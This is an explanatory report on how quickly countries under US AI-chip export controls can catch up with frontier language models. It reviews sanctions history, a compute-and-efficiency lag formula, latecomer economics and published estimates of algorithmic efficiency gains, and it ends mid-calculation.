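# How fast countries under hardware sanctions can build competitive large language models from open methods

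## What a late entrant is and what hardware sanctions cover

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to write, answer questions, produce code and work through problems. The most capable models at a given time make up the *frontier*. A *late entrant* is a developer or country that starts building language models after others have set that frontier. Some late entrants also face *hardware sanctions*, which are legal limits on selling a country advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, or on renting it access to such chips. The United States has imposed such limits on China since October 2022, and its current rules also cover Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries.

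Knowledge is much harder to restrict than hardware. Researchers publish *open methods*, training techniques described in enough detail for others to use. Several developers also release *open weights*, the parameters of a trained model, for anyone to download and run. A sanctioned country can therefore study leading developers' methods and run some of their models, even though it lacks the chips to train at the same scale. How fast can it then build competitive models of its own?

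### What catching up can mean

"Competitive" can mean three things that are easy to confuse: matching a particular past model, staying a constant distance behind frontier models as they improve, or catching up with them.

Matching a fixed past model is the easiest goal for a late entrant. The model doesn't change while the entrant collects chips and methods improve, so a developer with some hardware and enough patience will probably match it eventually. Staying a constant distance behind the leaders is harder, because the late entrant has to improve as fast as they do. This report measures that distance as the *lag*, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and a given developer or country matching it. Reaching the frontier requires improving faster than the leaders for long enough to bring the lag down to zero.

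A developer can keep matching past frontier models without catching up to the current frontier. Suppose it matches the best model of June 2024 in June 2025, and the best model of June 2025 in June 2026. It has reached two past targets, but its lag is still twelve months. To reach the frontier by June 2028, it would have to cover three years of the leaders' progress in two. Reports that it has matched last year's best model and that it remains a year behind would both be correct, but neither would show whether it will ever catch up.

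Comparing models released at different times also requires a common scale. One is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), for which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model.

### What training a model takes

Training takes chips, data, methods and staff. A model consists largely of parameters, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts. In *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the prediction errors. *Post-training* then shapes reasoning and task skills, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

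The data are mostly text and code. A developer can also train on the outputs of a more capable model. This is called *distillation*, and it lets a late entrant benefit from some of the leader's work without access to the leader's parameters. Better methods let a developer get more out of its chips. One published design, the *mixture of experts*, uses only a small part of a model's parameters for each token, so a very large model can take less compute to run than its size suggests. Improvements like this add up to an *efficiency gain*, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year. If the gain were 3 (an invented figure), a result that takes 900 chips for a month today would take 300 of the same chips for a month next year. Finally, the staff have to keep thousands of chips working together and find out which published techniques still work at large scale.

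The hardware side has a convenient unit. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that American officials once chose as a legal threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, drew its first line for AI chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and a chip can meet the processing part of that test with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. For ten thousand such chips at their theoretical peak, the time is

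10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 386 days.

The H100, a stronger chip from the American company Nvidia, can do about 990 trillion such operations a second at peak, based on the rating in National Law Review (2026). Ten thousand of those would need about 117 days. Real runs fall well short of peak, so both time estimates are too low. But a late entrant using the weaker chip would still need over three times as many chips or over three times as long, unless better methods make up the difference.

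### What stops at the border and what crosses it

Of these four inputs, sanctions act directly on chips, restricting both finished chips and the machines and software a country would need to make its own. Under the American "foreign direct product" rules, even a chip from a foreign plant can need an American licence if the plant relies on American technology, software or equipment. The United States also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking machines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

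The same report lists what remained open to China in September 2025: some advanced chips under licence, older-generation chip technology, materials, computing through third parties, research and development, open-source technology, and training for Chinese staff. The chip controls don't cover papers and code on how to train language models. They restrict people only in some cases. The 2022 rule required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production at certain Chinese plants, but its new licence requirement for China did not cover "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Neither provision prevents a machine-learning researcher from changing jobs.

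Model weights came closest to being added to the controlled list. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The official abstract limits the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose developers do not release the weights. Even this rule, the most ambitious American proposal, left open weights uncontrolled, and BIS dropped it before companies had to comply.

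*Remote access* means using chips in a data centre abroad over a network, without importing them. It is hard to classify as either hardware or knowledge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes earlier BIS advice that computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip therefore appeared able to rent one in Malaysia.

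### US chip controls from October 2022 to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. According to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the limits on chipmaking machines took effect immediately, those on American personnel on 12 October, and those on the chips themselves on 21 October. The machine controls targeted plants making advanced memory and those making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below.

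Under the rule, a processor needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also scored 4,800 or more on processing. The score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. BIS reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials start from refusal. BIS later clarified that it could still approve individual cases, though people often call the policy a ban and some lawyers regard the presumption as a bar in practice.

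A chip was restricted only if it met both parts of the test, so Nvidia could comply by reducing link speed alone. It cut the link speed of its restricted A100 and H100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Link speed matters in training because thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but the processors were still powerful. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. October 2022, the date of the first rule, is therefore a poor date for the start of real scarcity.

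The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Macau to its China chip controls in January 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October and effective from 17 November, replaced the old test with one based on total processing performance and performance density (processing power relative to chip area), so slower links no longer exempted a chip. The rule also extended licence requirements to more countries, with a presumption of denial for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries. The same presumption applied to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places, wherever they took delivery. Nvidia responded with another set of chips for China, including the H20, a cut-down H100 better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. In December 2024 BIS extended its China controls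 to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on.

The AI Diffusion Rule followed on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries would have needed no licences. Most other countries would have faced licensing requirements and limits on total computing power. Licence applications for China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of denial. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

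Many chronologies, including the Congressional Research Service's, therefore list the Diffusion Rule as rescinded in 2025. But BIS had only announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), most of the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed it and also restricted remote access. Meanwhile, companies were unsure whether older requirements that the Diffusion Rule had restated still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS settled one such question on 31 May 2026 by confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of companies from D:5 countries and Macau.

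Meanwhile, policy on individual chips went back and forth. The administration blocked Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, according to David Feith in a piece published by the Hudson Institute. (The Congressional Research Service's table dates the block to May, but its notes cite an Nvidia filing from April.) In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. By then Chinese regulators were raising security concerns about the H20, and in September they effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

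In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a 25% payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes how the administration implemented this. A proclamation of 14 January 2026 put a 25% tariff on such chips entering the United States, and a BIS rule of 15 January required them to pass through the country for testing before going on to China.

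That rule, in the Federal Register (2026), moved certain chips for users in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and stay within a limit on memory bandwidth. The H200 scores 15,832, more than three times the processing score that triggered the 2022 control. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and does not qualify. An exporter must also certify, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. But on 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

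### Country Group D:5 and two kinds of sanctioned country

Country Group D:5 is the column headed "U.S. Arms Embargoed Countries" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Membership depends on whether a country is under a US arms embargo, not on chips. The State Department identifies these countries and BIS copies its list; if the two differ, the State Department's version prevails. National Law Review counts 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran; North Korea is also a member. Macau is not, so the chip rules name it separately.

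Countries under hardware sanctions face different rules. The case-by-case route for the H200 is open to users in China and Macau, but not to those in Russia, Iran or North Korea. Iran is also under a comprehensive US Treasury embargo, so getting a BIS licence would not be its only obstacle.

The larger difference is that China designs and makes its own AI chips, of which Huawei's Ascend series is the best known. It has had some foreign help, as Huawei used other design firms as intermediaries to have Ascend chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Some experts see high-bandwidth memory as the main choke point in Chinese production. Still, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that domestic products will take 50% of China's AI chip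 market in 2026. Market share is weak evidence of quality here, because Washington restricts the competition and the Chinese government encourages buyers to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". That encouragement also means that sanctions are not the only reason Nvidia chips are missing from China. Because limits on finished chips create demand for Chinese substitutes, sanctions must also restrict the machines and memory that determine how many substitutes China can make and how good they are.

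Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot make competitive AI chips, so their developers depend on chips that someone sells, smuggles or rents to them. Failing that, they can adapt open weights, which takes far less compute than training a comparable model from scratch. Controls on advanced chipmaking machines matter less to these three countries than to China in the near term, because they have no large output of such AI chips for the controls to slow. China's lag is therefore a poor guide to theirs, even though all four countries can download the same papers and weights.

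## How compute, efficiency and delay determine the lag

A late entrant can match a past model largely by waiting, because training a model of a given quality costs less every year. But the improvements that lower this cost also help the leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) worked out the consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

### The access effect and the performance effect

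Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues attribute such falls to hardware that performs more operations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result. In their notation, i dollars buy f_h(i) operations, which yield a performance of f_a(f_h(i)), and both functions rise over time.

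The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance each year, for the richest developer as much as for the poorest.

Their example has three developers, with large, moderate and small budgets, and some capability X that appears once a model is good enough. At the start, nobody can train a model with X. As efficiency improves, the largest investor becomes able to train one, then the middle one does, and eventually even an individual can afford it. By then the largest investor is well past X, and the order of the three has not changed.

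Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe had already described both effects for data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). They noted that better efficiency does not change the ranking of developers who share the same algorithms and keep their other assets. The gap can still shrink if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve while others caught up. Individual benchmarks have such ceilings, so a follower can match the leader on an old test and still be behind in general.

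The three-developer example keeps budgets constant, gives everyone the same efficiency improvements and lets each developer use only the models it trains. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Both changes widen the gap, while open weights narrow it by giving outsiders a capability they could not afford to train. Hardware sanctions add another inequality, because a country that cannot buy the newest chips misses part of the improvement in f_h, regardless of how much its researchers learn from papers on algorithms.

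### Deriving the lag

How large is the resulting lag? The calculation below is this reference's own arithmetic, not a published estimate.

Suppose capability depends only on *effective compute*, meaning training compute multiplied by an index of how good the methods are. The leader's compute grows by a factor of h a year and the methods improve by a factor of k, the efficiency gain, so the leader's effective compute grows by kh. The follower trains with 1/R of the leader's compute, growing at the same rate, and learns methods d years late. Its effective compute is therefore smaller than the leader's by a factor of R for the chips and k^d for the methods. The lag L is the time the leader took to grow by that combined factor:

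(kh)^L = R × k^d

Taking logarithms gives

L = (ln R + d ln k) / ln(kh)

Take a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute (R = 10) that learns methods three months late (d = 0.25), with k = 3 and h = 5. Then

L = (2.303 + 0.275) / 2.708 ≈ 0.95 years, or about 11 months.

If the country learned every method immediately, the lag would still be about 10 months. The growth rates are in a plausible range. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.83 a year and the compute behind notable models by a factor of 4.1. The values of R and d are just round numbers.

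Nearly all of the lag in this example comes from chips. Halving the follower's compute again would add about three months. Learning methods a year late, instead of immediately, would add about five months, the same as losing two thirds of its compute, because a year of progress in methods is equivalent to tripling compute. So the leaders' secrecy could hurt a follower about as much as a fairly severe chip shortage, if they could keep their methods secret for a year.

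R is a ratio between training runs, not between national stocks of chips. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips could get R below 10 by concentrating its chips on one model, but that would leave fewer for its other developers and for serving users.

### When the follower's compute grows more slowly

The formula gives a constant lag only if both sides' compute grows at the same rate. If the follower's compute grows by g a year and g is less than h, R itself rises by a factor of h/g every year, and the lag widens by

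ln(h/g) / ln(kh) years a year.

With g = 3 and h = 5, the lag grows by 0.19 years, or about 2.3 months, each year. An 11-month lag reaches about 23 months after five years, even though the follower has multiplied its compute by 243.

The next table starts from the 11-month example and varies only g. Its last column gives the time the follower needs to match the best model the leader had at the starting date, calculated as (ln R + d ln k) / ln(kg).

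| Yearly growth of the follower's compute | Yearly change in the lag | Time to match the leader's starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | +7.1 months | 28 months |
| 3 | +2.3 months | 14 months |
| 5 (same as the leader) | none | 11 months |
| 10 | −3.1 months | 9 months |

In the row without growth, the country never adds another chip. Better methods alone still let it match the starting frontier model in 28 months, but it falls a further seven months behind the frontier every year.

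A country with twice the leader's growth rate, as in the bottom row, closes the lag in about 3.7 years. At that point it needs roughly a third more compute than the leader because its methods are still three months old.

The lag also depends on how fast the leader moves. If compute grew by a factor of 3 a year on both sides instead of 5, the same follower would be 14 months behind instead of 11. The gap in effective compute would be no larger, but the leader would have taken longer to cover it, so a growing lag doesn't always mean the follower is weakening.

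### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but there is evidence that some methods save more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, and the older LSTM, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. At a fairly high error the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a lower error, which takes larger training runs, 29 times as much. Other changes they tested, such as the choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), gave about the same saving at every scale. Their largest models had under 30 million parameters, so applying these results to frontier training requires extrapolation.

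If the pattern does hold at the frontier, a follower with little compute gains less from the same published paper. Suppose, as a limiting case, that methods improve results only when a developer's compute is growing. Then k drops out of the formula, and the lag in the example is ln 10 / ln 5, or about 17 months. A country with frozen compute would never match the starting model, whereas the original formula gave it a lag of 28 months. The truth is presumably somewhere between the original formula and this limiting case, and exactly where matters most for the countries with the least hardware.

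*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes equal gains at every scale in its main estimate of algorithmic progress and leaves direct measurement at different compute budgets to later research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding of Gundlach and colleagues but suggests that developers may have produced methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up. This explanation is more hopeful for a country short of chips, because its researchers would have reason to look for methods that work well on small budgets and might find some that the leaders had neglected.

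The formula also makes the simplifying assumption that k comes from outside and requires no resources from the follower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead makes progress in algorithms depend on the compute that researchers spend on experiments, and allows for new ideas getting harder to find. Its model probably overstates this dependence because compute is the only research input, a choice made partly for convenience. Still, a follower that copies published methods benefits from the leaders' experiments, while one that has to rediscover unpublished methods needs chips to run its own experiments. For the second follower, a chip shortage also lengthens d, so the two terms in the formula are no longer independent.

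The formula also leaves out distillation and open weights, either of which can give a follower capabilities that its own compute could not have produced. If a leader releases a frontier model's weights after a year, anyone with enough hardware to run the model can use it with a lag of at most a year, whatever R is, though their ability to train the next one may not have improved much.

Finally, compute is the only scarce input here, and no value of R captures a shortage of data or skilled staff.

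### The economists' case for latecomers

*Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962) argues that Marx was only half right to say that the advanced industrial country shows the backward one its own future. Once a backward country began to industrialise, its backwardness often changed the speed and manner of the process. Later economists took from this the idea that a latecomer can grow faster than the leader because it can borrow what the leader had to invent.

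Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, turn this into a model. Let q be a country's technology as a fraction of the world frontier. Each unit of effort that firms put into adopting technology yields improvements at a rate of θq^(−ε), where ε is positive and θ is the country's *absorptive capacity*, its ability to take in and build on outside knowledge. A smaller q means more to copy, so the same effort brings faster improvement. In the long run the country settles at

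q* = [θβπ / (Γ(ρ + g_W))]^(1/ε)

Here π is the profit from a new product, β the chance that the firm gets to keep it, Γ the cost of adoption, ρ the rate at which households discount the future and g_W the growth rate of the frontier.

In the long run, the country grows as fast as the frontier and stays a fixed distance behind it. If it grew more slowly, it would fall back until copying became easy enough to speed it up. It could not keep growing faster, because it would run out of things to copy. A higher adoption cost moves the country further back without changing its long-run growth rate. With ε = 1, doubling Γ halves q*. Latecomers grow faster than the frontier only while moving towards their long-run position, which may be well behind it.

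If sanctions worked like a higher adoption cost, they would lengthen the lag once and it would then stop growing. The compute formula gives a lag that widens as long as the follower's compute grows more slowly than the leader's. The results differ because Acemoglu and colleagues leave capital out of their model, so it has no equivalent of chips. A country that falls further behind has more ideas to borrow but no more hardware. Whether a sanctioned country's lag stabilises therefore depends on how much capability it can take from the leaders without matching their compute.

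*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models AI development in which a follower borrows from a leader. The follower advances at speed a through its own research and also closes a fraction δ of the remaining capability gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader advances at a constant speed v that is at least a, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. Borrowing stops when the gap is zero, so it cannot take the follower past the leader. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up with a leader that stops completely, because there is less to learn as the gap closes. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the model's parameters to them, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it.

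The latecomer argument depends on θ, which Acemoglu and colleagues relate to investment in science, higher education and technical training, and to barriers against new technology. For language models, θ would also depend on engineers who can turn a paper into a working training run, and probably on chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits grow with scale can look unremarkable in a small test, so a developer without much compute may have no good way to tell that a published technique is important. Hardware sanctions could therefore reduce what a country gains from open methods even if they don't restrict access to papers.

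The skills a latecomer needs also change as it gets closer to the frontier. In *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006) argue that countries far from the frontier can do well by investing heavily through existing firms and managers, whereas innovation near the frontier depends more on selecting the most able ones. In an earlier version of the paper (2002), they found that societies unable to make this switch never converge to the frontier, and that those who profit from the old policies may bribe politicians to keep them. A government that invests heavily in established AI companies could have the same problem, because the companies best at reproducing existing methods may not be the ones that find new ones.

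## Measured gains in training efficiency

The examples above assumed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by a factor of 3 a year. Published estimates of that factor range from about 1.6 to 60. A developer with a twentieth of the compute originally used to train a model would have to wait more than six years to match it at the lowest estimate, and about nine months at the highest.

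Researchers measure gains in training efficiency in three ways. They can pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line. They can also fit an equation relating capability, compute and date to many models. Both methods depend on which models developers happened to train, and often on rough estimates of the compute used. Researchers can avoid these problems by training old and new designs side by side in controlled experiments, but so far they have done this only at very small scale.

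### Estimates from past models

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next token in standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. The prediction error L falls as a model gets more parameters N and more training text D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

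Ho and colleagues added time to this equation. In their model, each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the product of those factors is the yearly gain in effective compute. In the best-fitting version, the compute needed to reach a fixed error halved every 8.4 months, which is an efficiency gain of a little under threefold per year. The 95% interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months.

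That interval is probably too narrow. The equation treats all developers at a given date as having equally good methods. The lead author, Anson Ho, later called this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for it could make the growth as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The study also covers only pretraining.

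*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models instead of prediction error. Its equation gives each model a capability and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty, and the difference between the two determines the expected score. To convert capability into compute, Ho and his co-authors needed to know how much capability extra compute buys when methods stay the same. They took this from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Better methods added 0.297 units a year at the frontier, so the yearly gain is

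exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The results here depend almost entirely on the 0.168 figure, which is based on only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone would give a fourfold annual gain, and the Llama 3.1 models alone would give a 20-fold gain. Across all three generations, the range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain.

Some other estimates are also near 3, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: the 8-month halving time, a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about 3 from a study of prices. The price study measured what users pay for a given benchmark performance, adjusted for cheaper hardware. This differs from what Ho and colleagues measured, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

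Ho's best guess is now that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he admits that his estimate could easily change. He raised his estimate partly because the older ones leave out most of post-training. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved as much on some benchmarks as they would have with ten times the training compute. They also use far more compute for each answer, so the compute used to run them offsets part of the saving in training.

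### Why catching up is faster

A late entrant cares most about how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The post takes a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median of the resulting rates is 16 times a year. An average weighted by the author's confidence in each line is 57, which the title rounds up to 60.

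The trend lines differ widely. At a score of 50, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 a year, and at a score of 45 by nearly 30,000. The line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band with far less estimated compute, too soon for better training methods to explain the drop. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on wasteful models like Grok 3, so the author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The average dropped to 44 but the median stayed at 16, which is a good reason to prefer the median. The author's overall estimate is a 20-fold reduction a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

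Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier for several reasons. Later developers know that the goal is achievable and often have a description of how it was done. They can also distil models that already have the capability, which accounts for some of the measured gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models its authors knew to be distilled, while the MIRI post includes them, arguing that real followers will use whatever models exist. A company racing to be first may also use compute carelessly, which makes it easy for the next one to match its results with less.

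The measured difference somewhat overstates the gain in training efficiency. Newer developers have had longer to tune their models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models are scored at full effort without counting the extra compute they use per answer.

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and beat the older one on benchmarks when allowed to reason, which is equivalent to training efficiency improving about 40 times a year. The smaller model costs more to use because it writes many more tokens per answer. But even before reasoning training, the two base models were very close in capability, so the saving in pretraining compute was also large.

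DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The MIRI post also predicted that within a year some model would reach about the same score with a twentieth of that. The commenter who had called the method unreliable predicted a thirteenth. So even a critic of the 60-fold estimate expected the compute needed for a given score to fall by much more than a factor of 3 a year.

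### How long a developer with a twentieth of the compute must wait

Suppose a developer's compute stays fixed at a twentieth of what was used to train a given model. The developer can match that model once better methods have cut the compute required by a factor of 20. If the requirement falls by a factor of k each year, this takes ln 20 / ln k years.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Wait |
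|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 2.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.1 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 0.7 years |

The uncertainty within each study is as important as the differences between the rows. The original interval from Ho and colleagues implies that a follower would wait 1.8 to 5 years. MIRI's interval for its overall estimate implies a wait of about seven months to more than four years. At the slowest efficiency gain in the range from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the wait would be infinite.

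The catch-up rates apply when a follower is trying to match a fixed model and can use the leaders' models and papers. If the leaders cut off its access to both, its rate would fall towards the frontier rate or below. Using 16 or 60 for both sides in the lag formula would be a mistake, because the leaders are not improving their own methods that fast.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The table assumes that a method saves the same share of compute for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues also tested newer components one at a time on a small Transformer, and most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together produced the 7.9-fold saving over the LSTM, while multiplying their separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total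 saving from 2012 to 2023 to about 76-fold, compared with about 22,000-fold at the rate from Ho and colleagues.

Scale can account for most of the discrepancy. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for notable models in 2023, the total saving rose to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the switch to the Transformer and the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, under which developers with more compute should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Epoch AI points out that this extrapolation reaches about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which did not test better data. The 3,360-fold estimate is therefore much less certain than the small savings that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly.

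Epoch AI's estimates for the Transformer roughly indicate how much less a small developer gains from a better method. Epoch AI estimates that the Transformer reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend holds, a developer with a twentieth of a larger rival's compute would get a reduction factor about 3.5 times smaller.

The waits in the table may also be too short. Part of the measured gain came from leaders applying the Transformer at ever larger scale, and a follower with constant compute doesn't get that part. It also can't save compute by replacing the LSTM when the model it wants to match is already a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give an example with mixture-of-experts models that grow every year. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM rises by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer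 stays at a factor of 2. A fast historical rate measured against an old design is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the compute needed to reproduce today's models will fall. If efficiency improves 2.1 times a year, a follower with a twentieth of the compute would need four years to match them.

The MIRI figures cover 2023 to 2025, when the leading models were already Transformers, and the compute needed for a fixed score still fell quickly. This suggests that the switch to Transformers does not account for all of the efficiency gains. Post-training and distillation explain some of the later drop, and data probably explains much of the rest.

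In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of these, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. This is encouraging for a country short of chips because the text collections are public. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, because a large model has enough capacity to absorb poor text as well as good.

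The overall rate was much less encouraging, at only 1.57 times a year between the 2019 recipe and data and those of 2025. This is the lowest of the estimates, and at that rate a follower with a twentieth of the compute would need 6.6 years to make up the difference. Patel and Han expect larger models to gain more. They also left out post-training, newly collected data and synthetic data (text written by other models). Their figure is best read as a low estimate of how much a small developer gains from openly published pretraining methods alone.

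### What it costs to invent a method

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers use to develop new methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers described their training in detail. Where he could, he estimated from each innovation's original paper the number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and can be tested without a full training run.

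Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under a limit on compute. Limiting compute to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. He infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because their existing hardware is probably enough for this kind of research.

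This is plausible as a claim about inventing methods in a country with as many chips as China, but the estimates are low. They cover the experiments in successful papers but leave out the failures and most of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that lots of ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale, according to Epoch AI. The half of the list that the limits would have ruled out also matters. Most of the innovations above the hardware limit are ways of training one model across many chips, and one of them needed the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Barnett also found that the number of operations used to develop a typical innovation, excluding negligible cases, grew by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the median in 2028 would be 10²⁴ operations, and he accepts that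 limits at that level might slow progress.

Using a method at the frontier costs far more than inventing it. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, gives enough detail about DeepSeek-V3 for a rough calculation. The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on about 22 tokens per parameter, or 15 trillion in total. With the 6 × N × D rule, that makes

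6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

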